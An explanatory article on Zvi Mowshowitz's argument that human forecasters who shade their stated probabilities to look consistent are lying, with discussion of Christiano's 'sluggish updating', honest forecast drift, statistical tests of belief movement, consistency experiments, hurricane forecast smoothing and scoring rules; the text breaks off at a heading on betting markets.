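# Dishonest update reporting: Zvi Mowshowitz on forecasters who misstate how their probabilities have changed

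## What the 2019 post argued

Dishonest update reporting is the practice of knowingly misstating how much one's probability for an event has changed. For example, a forecaster who said 75% last month might now believe 50% but announce 70%, because a 25-point drop would look bad. Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice in a 2019 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He argued that such a forecaster is lying, and that people who want accurate forecasts should treat him like any other liar.

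Mowshowitz now writes a newsletter about AI. He told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie, in *Bet on it*, that he had earlier bet on sports, traded at Jane Street Capital and then traded cryptocurrencies, jobs in which a wrong probability costs money.

### Beliefs and reports

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their forecasts imply. For example, over many forecasts of 75%, about three in four of the events should happen. A single outcome is weak evidence about a single forecast, since an event with a 75% chance fails to happen one time in four.

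An update is a change in the probability a forecaster believes, prompted by new evidence or a new argument. A report is the probability the forecaster states in public, which may differ from the belief. Shading means reporting a number other than the one believed because of how it will look. In the cases that concern Mowshowitz, the shaded number is usually too close to the previous one. He settled on the phrase "update reporting" only after a reader objected that "updating" means a change of mind, whereas the post was about what people publish. The correction matters because listeners see only a forecaster's reports.

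### Bob's recession forecast

Mowshowitz discussed a story from *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). In January someone asks Bob for the probability of a recession that summer, and Bob says 75%. By February he believes 50%. A second forecaster, Alice, has given a lower number than his. What should Bob say now?

He reasons roughly that if he stays at 75%, he still has an even chance of looking smarter than Alice, because he thinks a recession is as likely as not. If he drops to 50%, he loses credit for his January forecast even if it was good, and people immediately think less of him for wavering. He could stay at 75% now and retreat later. People would then also fault him for a bad February forecast, but that is only slightly worse than how they would judge him for wavering today.

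His best move depends on which number people judge. He should keep saying 75% if they look only at January, and go straight to 50% if they look only at February. More realistically, they care about both, so his best choice is somewhere in between. Christiano supposes that he says 70%.

Whether there is a recession by summer will be only weak evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose that Alice said 50%. A recession would favour Bob's 75% over her number by only 3 to 2, and no recession would favour hers by 2 to 1. Christiano's essay starts from the idea that comparing people's beliefs with their own later beliefs is a more reliable test than comparing them directly with reality. Bob's fall to 50% in February is early evidence that his January forecast of 75% was too high, so it is sensible for observers to count it against that forecast. Once Bob knows that they do, he has a reason to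 make the fall look small.

Christiano called the resulting pattern "sluggish updating", in which people's stated probabilities move too little at a time, whether or not they know it. An observer who sees Bob go from 75% to 70% should expect his real estimate to be lower still and his reports to keep falling. They may not, since Bob moves slowly in the hope that 75% will turn out to look reasonable. Christiano thought the pattern quite common. When one person says 70% and another says 50%, he expects the two numbers to move slowly towards each other, whereas two rational and honest people would move far enough that nobody could predict who would end up higher. He thought it even worse, and also common, for Bob to stay at 75% until the last defensible moment, because this is harder to notice and does more damage to what people know.

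### Where the incentive leads

Mowshowitz agreed that the incentive exists but objected to calling the updating "sluggish". Bob's belief has already reached 50% by February, and he knowingly reports a number that changes more slowly. The example doesn't settle whether most real forecasters in Bob's position know they are doing this, and Christiano leaned toward thinking they don't.

Mowshowitz objects to the calculation as well as the name. He points out that Christiano's calculation of Bob's "optimal strategy" includes no penalty for lying or for giving other people wrong information. The strategy is optimal only for someone who cares solely about how others evaluate him and can deceive them without consequence unless they catch him. Mowshowitz then asks what else such a person would do.

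Mowshowitz says observers assign blame through "asymmetric justice", his term for a system in which bad acts add to a person's tally and good acts never reduce it. Forecasters are easy to blame under such a system because anyone can prove a mistake by comparing a forecast with the outcome, or an inconsistency by comparing two forecasts, while good judgement is much harder to prove. Telling people more about how his beliefs changed therefore gives them more to use against Bob. Mowshowitz thinks it is difficult to give even one reasonable answer, and impossible to give a series of answers over several months without ever showing a mistake or a change of course.

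Bob therefore has reason to do more than shade a single report. He would do better to give no number at all. If he must speak, he should say something he can later deny and try to get rid of the record. He also gains when listeners lack common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. Ten people may each remember that Bob said 75%, but if none of them can count on the others to remember it, challenging him is risky. Even facts about how things turned out are a danger to him, since they may contradict what he said or what people believe he implied. Bob does best where people know least, an end point Mowshowitz calls "full anti-epistemology".

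Alice reports what she believes on principle, so her record shows when her probabilities jumped. Observers who prize steadiness will rate Bob as smarter and more capable. Some may also punish Alice because they think she doesn't know the unwritten rules and would make a poor ally. People will listen to Bob next year if they decide whom to listen to by reputation.

This is an argument about incentives. Mowshowitz names no real forecaster and gives no figures on how many people distort their reports or by how much. The most alarming steps depend on the assumption that Bob cares only about how he is evaluated. A forecaster with ordinary scruples would stop well before destroying records, and one whose audience insists on numbers would lose standing by being vague. A weaker claim does not need this assumption. Where people punish visible changes of mind, every clear, dated forecast is a liability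 to the person who made it, so even a fairly honest forecaster has some reason to make fewer.

### Christiano's three remedies

Christiano had suggested three ways to reduce the problem, though he had reservations about them. Mowshowitz thought all three were unlikely to work if Bob is willing to lie.

One option was to stop treating changes of mind as evidence. Observers would judge Bob on all his predictions and ignore how he got from one to the next. Mowshowitz objected that this throws away vital information, having explained at the start of the essay how informative the changes are. He also thought it unrealistic, because even if some observers managed it, others would go on punishing Bob for changing his mind, and he would still have to worry about them.

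Another proposal was to have people explicitly predict one another's changes of belief, so that Alice, for example, would get credit for predicting that Bob would lower his probability. Mowshowitz called the scheme convoluted and unnatural, and otherwise mostly quoted Christiano's own remarks that it "literally wouldn't work" and was "a recipe for epistemic catastrophe". One obvious weakness is that Bob controls the number Alice is trying to predict, so he can make her wrong by refusing to change it.

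The last was social disapproval of sluggish updating, though Christiano raised objections to it himself. He feared that people penalized for small updates might stop updating altogether, which would be much worse. He also thought that a second distorting incentive would correct the first only if the two balanced perfectly, and that removing the first would be safer. Sluggish updating is also hard to detect in any single case, because correct updating can produce a long run of small moves in one direction too.

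Mowshowitz agreed and argued that Bob never wanted to update. Bob already regrets having said 75%, because with a number on record he can no longer just say "probably" each time the evidence changes. He moved to 70% only because not moving would have looked worse. Bob is already penalized for moving at all, and Mowshowitz thought that adding a penalty for moving too little would leave almost no chance of getting his incentives right. Bob would find another way to game the system, and observers would not know what it was. Without the new penalty, they at least know that 70% from Bob means something lower, perhaps 50%, and Mowshowitz wrote that predictable bad calibration "is much easier to fix."

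### What shading costs the listener

A little arithmetic makes that last claim more exact. The formula that follows is an illustration and appears in neither Mowshowitz's post nor the passages of Christiano's that he quotes. Suppose that Bob mixes his previous report with his present belief in fixed proportions:

new report = w × old report + (1 − w) × belief

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight Bob gives to looking consistent. One justification for the rule is that it minimizes Bob's total discomfort, if that discomfort equals w times the squared distance from his old report plus (1 − w) times the squared distance from his belief.

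Suppose w is 0.8 and Bob believes 50% from February onwards. In February he reports 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50, which is 70%. He then reports 66% in March, 62.8% in April, 60.2% in May and 58.2% in June, though he has learned nothing new since February. Suppose also that a shop owner relies on Bob's forecasts and puts off hiring while the chance of a recession is above 60%. If Bob had reported honestly, she could have hired in February. Instead she waits until June, because May's 60.2% is still above her limit.

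She could do better if she knew his habit. Turned round, the formula becomes:

belief = old report − (old report − new report) ÷ (1 − w)

Bob's report fell by 5 points in February. If she knows that w is 0.8, she divides 5 by 0.2 to get 25, then subtracts that from 75 to recover his true belief of 50%. If she has to guess w, she infers 65% from a guess of 0.5 and 25% from a guess of 0.9. The same announcement of 70% can lead her to think a recession fairly likely or fairly unlikely, depending on her guess about Bob's character.

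If Bob's habit is steady, she can soon work out w from his reports. They fall by 5 points, then 4, then 3.2, and w is the ratio of each fall to the one before, 0.8. The method fails if his belief also changes. If Bob had come to believe 40% in March, he would have said 64%, and she would have seen a fall of 5 points followed by one of 6, which no fixed belief can produce when w is below 1. She would know that something had changed, but not what. Even so, a patient listener can learn something from a steady habit, especially over many forecasts. If Bob fears a penalty for small steps, he may not have a steady habit, and then she has no w to estimate. He might stay at 75% until May and then drop all at once, switch to saying "likely", or vary the size of his moves so that they show no pattern.

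This is a modest defence of predictable shading. Listeners can correct for it only if they know that Bob shades, and everyone else takes 70% at face value. The correction also does nothing for Alice's reputation. Mowshowitz further argued that elaborate countermeasures reward people for studying the procedures and how to trick them, which widens Bob's advantage over Alice.

### Mowshowitz's own answer

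Mowshowitz offered only makeshift solutions for a group that already has a Bob and still wants his insight. Listeners can try to convince Bob that they will reward correct updates and honest reports, then infer what he believes by allowing for his incentives and biases. They can also give him a stake in the group having an accurate picture. But outside very small groups there is not enough of a stake to share among everyone, and a stake helps only if Bob thinks that honesty is how groups succeed. Mowshowitz doubted that most Bobs think so, especially about something as intangible as a probability. He accepted that a mathematical score or a bet could get accurate numbers from a willing liar, but only if people evaluated him on nothing else, which is rare because people nearly always end up using their own judgement too.

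Mowshowitz's main answer was that the group had "lost early." It had accepted that Bob was working to look good, and it had never valued honesty enough over looking good for honesty to become the way to look good. It had not taught such virtues or chosen people who had them, and it had kept Bob on after noticing what he was doing.

He contrasted this with an unnamed financial firm where he had once worked. The firm told new staff on their first day that they must always be ready to explain their reasoning and work to improve it, and that it would fire anyone it caught lying about anything, including a probability estimate. He wrote that the firm did not have to worry about people like Bob, though subtler distortions remained, some of them reactions to the virtues it rewarded. Partly because of these distortions, the firm turned out not to be a good place for him.

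## Dishonest reports, slow beliefs and honest drift

A firm that fires people for misstating probabilities needs to detect misstatements, but it can rarely do so from the announced numbers alone. Suppose Bob said 75% in January and says 70% in February. He could have reached 70% in at least three ways.

| | What the evidence supports | What Bob believes | What Bob says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest report | 50% | 50% | 70% |
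| Slow belief | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Honest drift | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If Bob reports dishonestly, he knows the better number and keeps it to himself. If his belief is slow, he says what he thinks, but his opinion has not moved as far as it should have. Honest drift involves no error, since the evidence supports 70% this month and may well support 66% next month. Mowshowitz's "dishonest update reporting" covers only the dishonest report, while Christiano's "sluggish updating" also covers slow beliefs.

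### Slow beliefs

During LessWrong's review of older posts, a commenter argued that Mowshowitz had misread Christiano on this point. Christiano used the story of Bob's calculation as a convenient way to describe what observers reward, not as an account of how people think. He expected the incentive to produce "unconscious bias rather than conscious misrepresentation", and suspected that it distorted the beliefs of many reasonable people on important questions. To explain the mismatch, the commenter suggested that Mowshowitz might believe dishonesty is the typical case, might use "dishonest" broadly enough to include unconscious distortion, or might have chosen to write about the liars.

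Another reader said it is reasonable to update slowly while gathering evidence beyond logical argument. Mowshowitz agreed that updating too slowly is "definitely not dishonest" and said that almost everyone does it.

The commenter's criticism represents Christiano fairly. It doesn't refute Mowshowitz's argument about liars, but it limits when his remedy applies. Firing Bob makes sense if he lied, but if his belief itself was slow to change, he has nothing to confess. His colleagues would then do better to help him notice the habit, which Christiano had mentioned as one way to counter it.

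Christiano (2016), in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, had already suggested how such a distortion could arise. People badly want to look good but have a limited ability to lie, so their conscious beliefs do not mainly track reality. On this view, if Bob would be embarrassed to say 50% but could not convincingly say 70% while believing 50%, he comes to believe 70%. The line between lying and self-deception will not always be sharp. For example, Bob might avoid working out a February number because he suspects he won't like it.

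Beliefs can also change too slowly when nobody's reputation is at stake. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. News that should move Bob from 75% to 50% may well be strong enough for people to underweight it, even if they have never announced a forecast.

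### Why a correct forecast can drift

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities he might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. If Bob says 50% but expects to average 45% tomorrow, he already has reason to say 45%. Because the rule fixes only the average, Bob can be nearly certain which way his forecast will move, as long as a small chance of a large move the other way balances the likely small move.

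Christiano's own example shows how far this can go. Bob thinks an event is 50% likely. If it is coming, each day has a 1% chance of producing a sign of it. If it is not coming, no sign ever appears. Each day without a sign multiplies the odds on the event by 0.99, so the odds halve about every 69 days. They fall from 1:1 to 1:2 to 1:4, which means the probability falls from 50% to 33% to 20%.

Bob has made no mistake on any of those days. On the first morning, there is a 0.5% chance (50% × 1%) that a sign will appear that day and raise his forecast to 100%. Otherwise his forecast will fall to about 49.75%. The weighted average is 0.005 × 100 + 0.995 × 49.75, which is 50%, so he would be wrong to lower his forecast today even though he is 99.5% sure it will be lower tomorrow.

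A deadline has a similar effect. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the forecasting website Metaculus, described someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of rolling at least one zero starts at about 65%. If no zero appears, it falls every day, to 61%, 57%, 52% and so on, until it reaches 10% before the last roll. The daily falls get larger as the deadline approaches, even though nobody is updating slowly.

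The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained in a Facebook post about people whose beliefs move slowly in predictable directions. He wrote that a slightly better reasoner spends a lifetime watching others creep towards positions the reasoner reached six years earlier, while the reasoner's own beliefs follow a random walk. He wondered whether Metaculus would do better to predict its own forecast three years ahead.

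Gregory Lewis replied in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a steady trend is a very unreliable sign of irrationality. People who favour one outcome should expect most of the coming evidence to favour it too. Lewis imagines a forecaster who, in January 2022, gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Good news for Macron might raise that to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. The forecaster should therefore expect the next move to be upward, and a run of good news would produce the steady climb that Yudkowsky disliked.

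The same thing happens with quantities when the possible outcomes are lopsided. A new company will most likely fail, so a forecast of its eventual value usually falls month by month and occasionally jumps. Lewis thinks a symmetrical random walk is the special case, which occurs when a forecaster is close to 50% or the quantity being forecast is as likely to turn out high as low.

Being ahead of the crowd is not good evidence of skill either. Lewis considers ten questions on which the crowd correctly says 90%, so nine of the events happen. Someone who says 99% every time will see the crowd move towards that position nine times out of ten. But that person is the worse forecaster, with a Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.196 compared with the crowd's 0.180.

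One reader accepted the mathematics but still defended part of Yudkowsky's complaint, arguing that sluggish forecasters produce predictable movement more often than correct ones do, so seeing it should raise suspicion somewhat. The reader suggested a ratio of about 2 to 1 for Metaculus but admitted making the number up. At that ratio, someone who thought there was a 1 in 2 chance that a forecaster was sluggish would raise it to 2 in 3 after seeing such movement. The reader is right in principle, but the ratio must depend heavily on the question. A steady fall is almost no evidence of sluggishness when the forecaster is watching the ten-sided die. It is more suspicious when there is no deadline and the forecaster started near 50%.

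A collection of forecasts is more informative than one because honest drift cancels out across many questions, as some forecasts slide and others jump the opposite way. If everyone updates correctly, yesterday's change does not predict the direction of today's on average. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Across all of them, a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next, which the analysis attributed to random noise in the forecasts. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum over one day and none over two. This is weak evidence against very slow updating at Metaculus, since the noise could hide some of it.

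The figures are also medians of many people's predictions, and a median can lag even if no individual does. The blogger Scott Alexander had raised this possibility after seeing a Metaculus forecast fall almost every day. If old predictions of 80% stay in the pool while a few newcomers a day enter 10%, the combined figure falls gradually.

### Small steps and accurate forecasters

The small size of Bob's move from 75% to 70% is not in itself suspicious, because good forecasters usually make small moves. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The main sample was 515 people who worked independently. On average, they made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 points at a time. The "superforecasters", whom the organizers chose for their accuracy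 and then put in teams, made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points. Among the independent forecasters too, those who made frequent, small updates were the most accurate.

Much of the small-step forecasters' advantage came from better first forecasts, which left less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling people to take smaller steps. They recalculated everyone's last forecasts with larger or smaller updates and found that 65% of the forecasters would have scored better with larger ones and only 25% with smaller ones. The typical forecaster was therefore a little too slow, though making everyone's updates 20–30% larger improved the average score by just 0.3%.

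Restating an old forecast was a different habit from changing it slightly, and forecasters who often restated theirs tended to be less accurate. This is relevant to the version of Bob who stays at 75% until the last defensible moment. But repeating a forecast is not dishonest in itself, since a person may have looked again and found no reason to change it.

The study can't show how much of the slowness was in people's beliefs and how much in their reports, because it treats the reports as a reasonable stand-in for beliefs. That is a fair assumption in a tournament that scored accuracy and gave people little reason to misstate their beliefs. It would be much less safe for Bob, whose audience punishes him for changing his mind.

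### A test for too much or too little movement

The rule about expected values also leads to a statistical test of whether forecasts move by the right amount. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. If someone starts at p, updates correctly and eventually learns the answer, then:

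expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p)

To prove this, suppose a forecast moves from q to r in one step. Because r must average q, the average of (r − q)² is the average of r² minus q². When we add up all the steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the average of the final probability's square minus p², where p is the first probability. The final probability is 0 or 1, so it equals its square, and its average is p. The squared changes therefore add up to p − p², or p(1 − p), on average.

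Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

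Shading tends to produce too little movement, whereas people who keep changing their minds without becoming surer show too much. Suppose Bob starts at 50% and expects news that is equally likely to take his belief to 70% or to 30%, after which he will learn the answer. If he reports honestly, the expected movement is 0.25. If he gives his old report four-fifths of the weight, he will announce 54% or 46%, and the expected movement falls to about 0.237. The shortfall is only 5%, so an observer would need a great many forecasts to notice it. The figures would be the same if Bob sincerely believed 54% or 46%, so the test can detect slow updating but can't show whether he is lying. For that, an observer needs other evidence of what Bob believes. When he announces 54%, for example, someone could privately offer him a bet that wins him $40 if the event happens and loses him $60 if it does not. The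 bet is worth taking if he believes 70% but not if he believes 54%.

A single series of forecasts is never enough to show that a forecaster updates too little. In Christiano's example of the missing sign, there is a 50% chance that the event is not coming, and in that case Bob's probability falls from 50% towards zero in tiny steps. The squares of those steps add up to less than 0.001, while the expected total across all cases is 0.25. The expected total is higher because it includes the cases where the sign appears and Bob jumps to 100%.

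Even a modest collection of questions may not be enough. For 20 independent questions that all start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's most cautious method gives no lower limit on total movement. For 200 such questions, total movement should average 50 and will lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. Their main test is sharper because it uses an approximation that works well for large samples.

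The test has other limits. It cannot find a fault in any step that starts at exactly 50%, so it would pass someone who always moved from 50% to 75%, which breaks the expected-value rule. It also needs probabilities. A series of expected values, such as forecasts of next year's inflation, could swing by any amount and still be correct, unless the forecaster also says how uncertain each forecast is.

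Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters from the same tournament and found about 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified. After removing what looked like trading noise, they found that prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by roughly the right amount. Atanasov and colleagues ran a version of the test and found that forecasters who took small steps came close to the correct amount of movement, while those who took large steps moved far too much.

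On this measure the tournament's forecasters had the opposite fault to Bob's. This is consistent with the finding that most of them would have gained from larger updates, because a forecaster can swing back and forth too much and still finish short of where the evidence points. It also doesn't refute Christiano, whose claim was about people who lose standing when they visibly change their minds.

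### Nate Silver's election forecasts

Mowshowitz has both praised and criticized the election forecasts of Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. After the 2020 US presidential election, he compared Silver's model with the betting markets. The model gave Joe Biden about a 70% chance on June 1 and about 90% just before the vote. Mowshowitz thought 70% might have been too high so early, and that one could argue for as little as 50%, but he called the later movements highly sensible. Biden's polling lead was growing and Donald Trump was running out of time. By Lewis's argument, one would expect a steady rise when a favourite keeps getting good news.

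The market price hardly moved on the same news. It implied about a 38% chance for Trump on July 20 and stayed roughly there until November 3, and Mowshowitz likened the market to a stopped clock. He had bet against the market and won, so he was not a neutral judge. He thought the price reflected a clash between bettors with two incompatible pictures of reality. If so, the price could be slow to change without any bettor misreporting a belief.

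He was harsher about Silver's 2016 model, which he thought had swung too far. It made Trump the favourite on July 30 and gave Hillary Clinton an 87% chance nine days later. He also thought probabilities in the mid to high 80s were too confident with so much of the campaign left.

Clinton's chance rose by at least 37 points, which the movement test counts as about 0.137 (0.37 squared). A correct forecaster who starts at 50% should expect total movement of only 0.25 by the time the result is known, so the model's forecast moved more than half that amount in nine days. This is a lot, but a single series can move that much by chance. The total would have to pass about 2.07 before Augenblick and Rabin's proven limit ruled out correct updating with 95% confidence. Mowshowitz's criticism therefore depends on a judgement about how much nine days of polls can reveal three months before an election.

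It may also depend on which forecast he meant, because Silver published several at once and Mowshowitz did not specify. Gawker's *Don't Listen to Nate Silver, Listen to Me* reported two of them between that summer's party conventions. One used polls, the economy and historical data and gave Clinton 59.5%. The other, the "Now-cast", estimated who would win an election held that day and gave Trump 53.8%. Atanasov and colleagues note that the version with economic indicators made smaller updates than the one that used polls alone. Silver was not shading by publishing different numbers side by side, since each had its own stated method or question.

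Mowshowitz complained that a model's probabilities moved too much in 2016, whereas a forecaster who shades their probabilities to look consistent moves them too little. Mowshowitz is not known to have accused Silver of dishonest reporting.

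## Why shading pays and what might stop it

Bob shades his forecasts because he expects people to think less of him for changing his mind. Experiments suggest he is partly right. People treat consistency as a sign of skill, but they usually care more about accuracy when they can see it.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, asked 64 people to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. Everyone knew that both texts had the same number of e's, but not that the number was 233. Another 32 people each chose one of two estimators for a third, similar task, and earned more if that estimator was accurate. They saw only how far apart each estimator's two answers were, and three-quarters picked the more consistent estimator.

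The estimators anticipated this. They earned an extra €10 if chosen, and their two answers differed by 17 on average. In a control group of 72 people, where nobody was being chosen, the average difference was 54. Consistent people in the control group also tended to be more accurate, so consistency was a reasonable signal of accuracy. That link almost disappeared among those competing to be chosen, which Falk and Zimmermann attribute to poor estimators imitating good ones.

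Bob has a similar incentive. In the experiment, the right answer was the same for both texts and no news arrived in between, so a changed answer could only reveal a mistake. Falk and Zimmermann note that repeating an old answer would look rigid or even stupid if everyone knew that circumstances had changed. Bob's case falls between these two, because his listeners often can't tell whether the economy changed in February or he misjudged it in January.

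A second experiment tested what happens when useful information does arrive. Twenty-eight people estimated the number of peas in a bowl, and an experimenter recorded their answers. They then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615 and could revise their own. Another 26 people received the same information before giving any estimate. The bowl held 3,000 peas. The people who had already given a number were on average 512 peas further from the truth than the others, even though their pay depended only on accuracy. Twenty-three of the 28 could have improved on their first estimate just by switching to 2,615. The experiment can't show whether they wanted to look consistent or had come to believe their first number more firmly after writing it down.

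Falk and Zimmermann's model shows when sticking to an old choice pays. Strong people know the right choice, while weak people rely on unreliable signals, so only weak people ever have reason to switch. Suppose a weak person's latest signal contradicts an earlier choice, leaving a probability *l* of one-half or less that the earlier choice was right. The person does better by sticking to it if:

α × β ≥ 1 − 2*l*

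Here α is the share of people who are strong, and β is the loss from being known as weak, on a scale where choosing correctly is worth 1. If *l* is 40% and half of all people are strong, β need only be 0.4. Oddly, the formula implies that the larger the share of strong people, the more a weak person gains by passing as strong.

The result depends on the audience taking any change as proof of weakness. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2020) summarizes two models that make different assumptions and reach different conclusions. In Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole's 1996 model, able people learn faster, so experts overreact to early information to look able, then become too reluctant to change their decisions later. In Wei Li's 2007 model, changing a prediction can itself be a sign of competence. Reputation could therefore push Bob to change his stated probability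 too much or too little, depending on how his listeners think a good forecaster behaves.

### When listeners can see who was right

In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) compared the two qualities directly. In three experiments, nearly 700 students advised imaginary schools on whether to close for snow. They saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday, then learned how much snow fell. They rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

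Students trusted forecasts that changed and proved right more than forecasts that stayed the same and proved wrong. The average ratings were 3.25 against 2.96 in the first experiment and 3.29 against 3.10 in the second. In the third they were 3.21 against 3.11, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. But before the students knew how much snow had fallen, they trusted changed forecasts less than unchanged ones, by between 0.14 and 0.32 points.

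Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not give up accuracy for consistency. They describe an October 2016 storm in western Washington State. Forecasters had warned of historic winds on Saturday, and although the danger was receding by late Friday, they did not immediately soften the warning. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused the forecasters of exaggerating.

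Bob's situation gives him less reason to be honest. The students learned the outcome at once, and a forecast of four inches is plainly wrong if six inches fall, but nobody can show from a single summer that 70% was wrong. Even ten forecasts reveal little. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that if a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten independent events, anything from five to nine of them happening is consistent with good calibration. Listeners who can't judge Bob's accuracy may well judge him by his consistency, which they can check immediately.

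### Hurricane forecasts that move slowly on purpose

The US National Hurricane Center openly smooths its forecasts of where storms will go. Zelinsky and Pasch (2023), in the center's training slides *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, call the previous official forecast "a strong constraint" on the next one. They warn that making a big change and then reversing it can damage credibility, so forecasters normally change the forecast in small steps. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011), another presentation, gives the same advice under the heading "Don't Make Any Sudden Moves!", but allows such moves when forecasters really have to make them. Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024), in *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters*, write that official forecasts must keep continuity to maintain public confidence.

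Both sets of slides use Hurricane Dennis as an example. The official forecast put the storm's track over the far west of Florida when the computer models suddenly shifted towards New Orleans. The forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. Within a day the models had swung back, and the official track was near the middle of their range and very close to the path Dennis took.

This case shows that caution can be honest. If models often swing back, a forecaster who moves only part of the way toward them may be reporting what they really believe. Moving less than that to protect the center's credibility would be shading. The center chose the case to illustrate its policy, so it doesn't show that smoothing usually helps.

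The center also lets readers see what it is doing. During Hurricane Irene in 2011, a forecaster wrote in the public discussion that the official track had moved to the right but was still to the left of the models' consensus. Someone who disliked the smoothing could look up the consensus instead, whereas Bob's listeners have no second number to check. Disclosure removes the deception, but people who look only at the official track still get a forecast that may lag behind the evidence.

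### Other pressures on forecasters

Forecasters have reasons to misreport besides wanting to look consistent. Gelman and colleagues, some of whom worked on *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 US election, describe pressures that push forecasts in several directions. Readers want to know who will win, so forecasters benefit from sounding confident. In 2016 the cartoonist Scott Adams gave Donald Trump a 98% chance of a landslide and the neuroscientist Sam Wang gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning, and both kept their audiences.

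Other forecasters have reason to be too cautious, because a bold mistake may hurt them more than a bold success helps. Gelman and colleagues point out that events FiveThirtyEight gave an 80% chance happened 88% of the time, and events it gave a 20% chance happened 14% of the time. They warn that these figures come from only a few election years. Silver had said publicly that he favoured fairly conservative choices, so the pattern is not evidence of concealment.

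News organizations create a pressure opposite to Bob's. They want something new every day, but a good election forecast may barely change for months, which tempts forecasters to overstate small movements. A listener who assumed that every forecaster was moving too slowly would misread some of them.

The argument about elections is mostly about what incentives would lead people to do. There is some evidence from economics that forecasters respond to such incentives. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) reports signs of strategic bias in surveys of professional forecasters.

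### Scoring the forecast every day

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested treating Bob as if he repeated his latest forecast every day until he replaced it. Once the outcome was known, Bob would receive a log score for each day, which is the logarithm of the probability he had given to what happened. If he believes 50% and says so, he expects to score ln 0.5, or −0.693, a day. If he says 70%, he expects:

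0.5 × ln 0.7 + 0.5 × ln 0.3 = −0.780

Shading worsens his score by 0.087 a day, or about 2.4 over the 28 days of February. He also gains nothing by defending his January forecast, since he can no longer change January's score.

The commenter said that FiveThirtyEight had evaluated itself this way. Gelman and colleagues report that its calibration check included forecasts from every available date, but checking calibration is not the same as adding up log scores.

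Mowshowitz liked the idea, but repeated his condition that people judge Bob on nothing else. The arithmetic supports him, because saying 55% instead of 50% worsens Bob's expected score by only 0.005 a day, about a seventeenth of the loss from saying 70%. If listeners give Bob even slight credit for looking steady, he will still do best by shading a little.

Mowshowitz added that the scores would need adjusting for different questions and time frames, and he expected people to find ways to exploit the measure once they cared about it. Averaging each forecaster's daily scores is a natural adjustment, but it can reward misstated forecasts. Suppose Bob is forecasting a question that closes as soon as a recession begins. He thinks there is a 50% chance that one will begin after 30 days, and that otherwise the question will run for 150. His first day's forecast makes up 1/30 of his average if there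 is a recession but only 1/150 if there is not, so he gets the best expected score by opening with 83%, not 50%. Adding up the daily scores avoids this problem, but then long questions count for more than short ones.

Daily scoring may also be the wrong way to choose whom to hire. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, consider an employer who wants only skilled forecasters and knows that applicants may misreport to look skilled. They find that, among tests with no random element, the best one judges a single prediction made at a well-chosen time. But someone who relies on Bob's forecasts every month needs him to have a reason to be honest in each one.

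### Prizes for the best forecaster

Forecasting competitions often give the prize to the contestant with the highest total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that having many events does not guarantee that contestants will be even roughly honest under this rule, although many people had assumed it would.

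In their counterexample, one contestant knows the true chance of every event and the others know nothing, so their honest forecast is always 50%. Suppose each event has a true chance of either 90% or 10%, and the contest scores forecasts by squared error. If the expert reports these numbers honestly, she beats her rivals only if the likelier result occurs in more than 70% of the events. If she says 70% and 30% instead, she wins as long as it occurs in more than 60%. This worsens her expected score but makes her more likely to win.

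With 32 events, an honest expert would lose this contest less than one time in a thousand, so hedging gains her very little. But if she cares only about winning, she has no reason to give up even that small gain. Weak contestants have the opposite incentive, to report extreme probabilities and hope for luck.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be nearly truthful if each thinks they could win and is uncertain enough about the events and the other's forecasts. These conditions are harder to meet in a long contest, where the better forecaster tends to pull ahead. Researchers have designed fairer prize rules, but organizers rarely use them. A top prize may therefore stop Bob from staying close to his old forecast but make him shade in response to his rivals.

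### Betting markets

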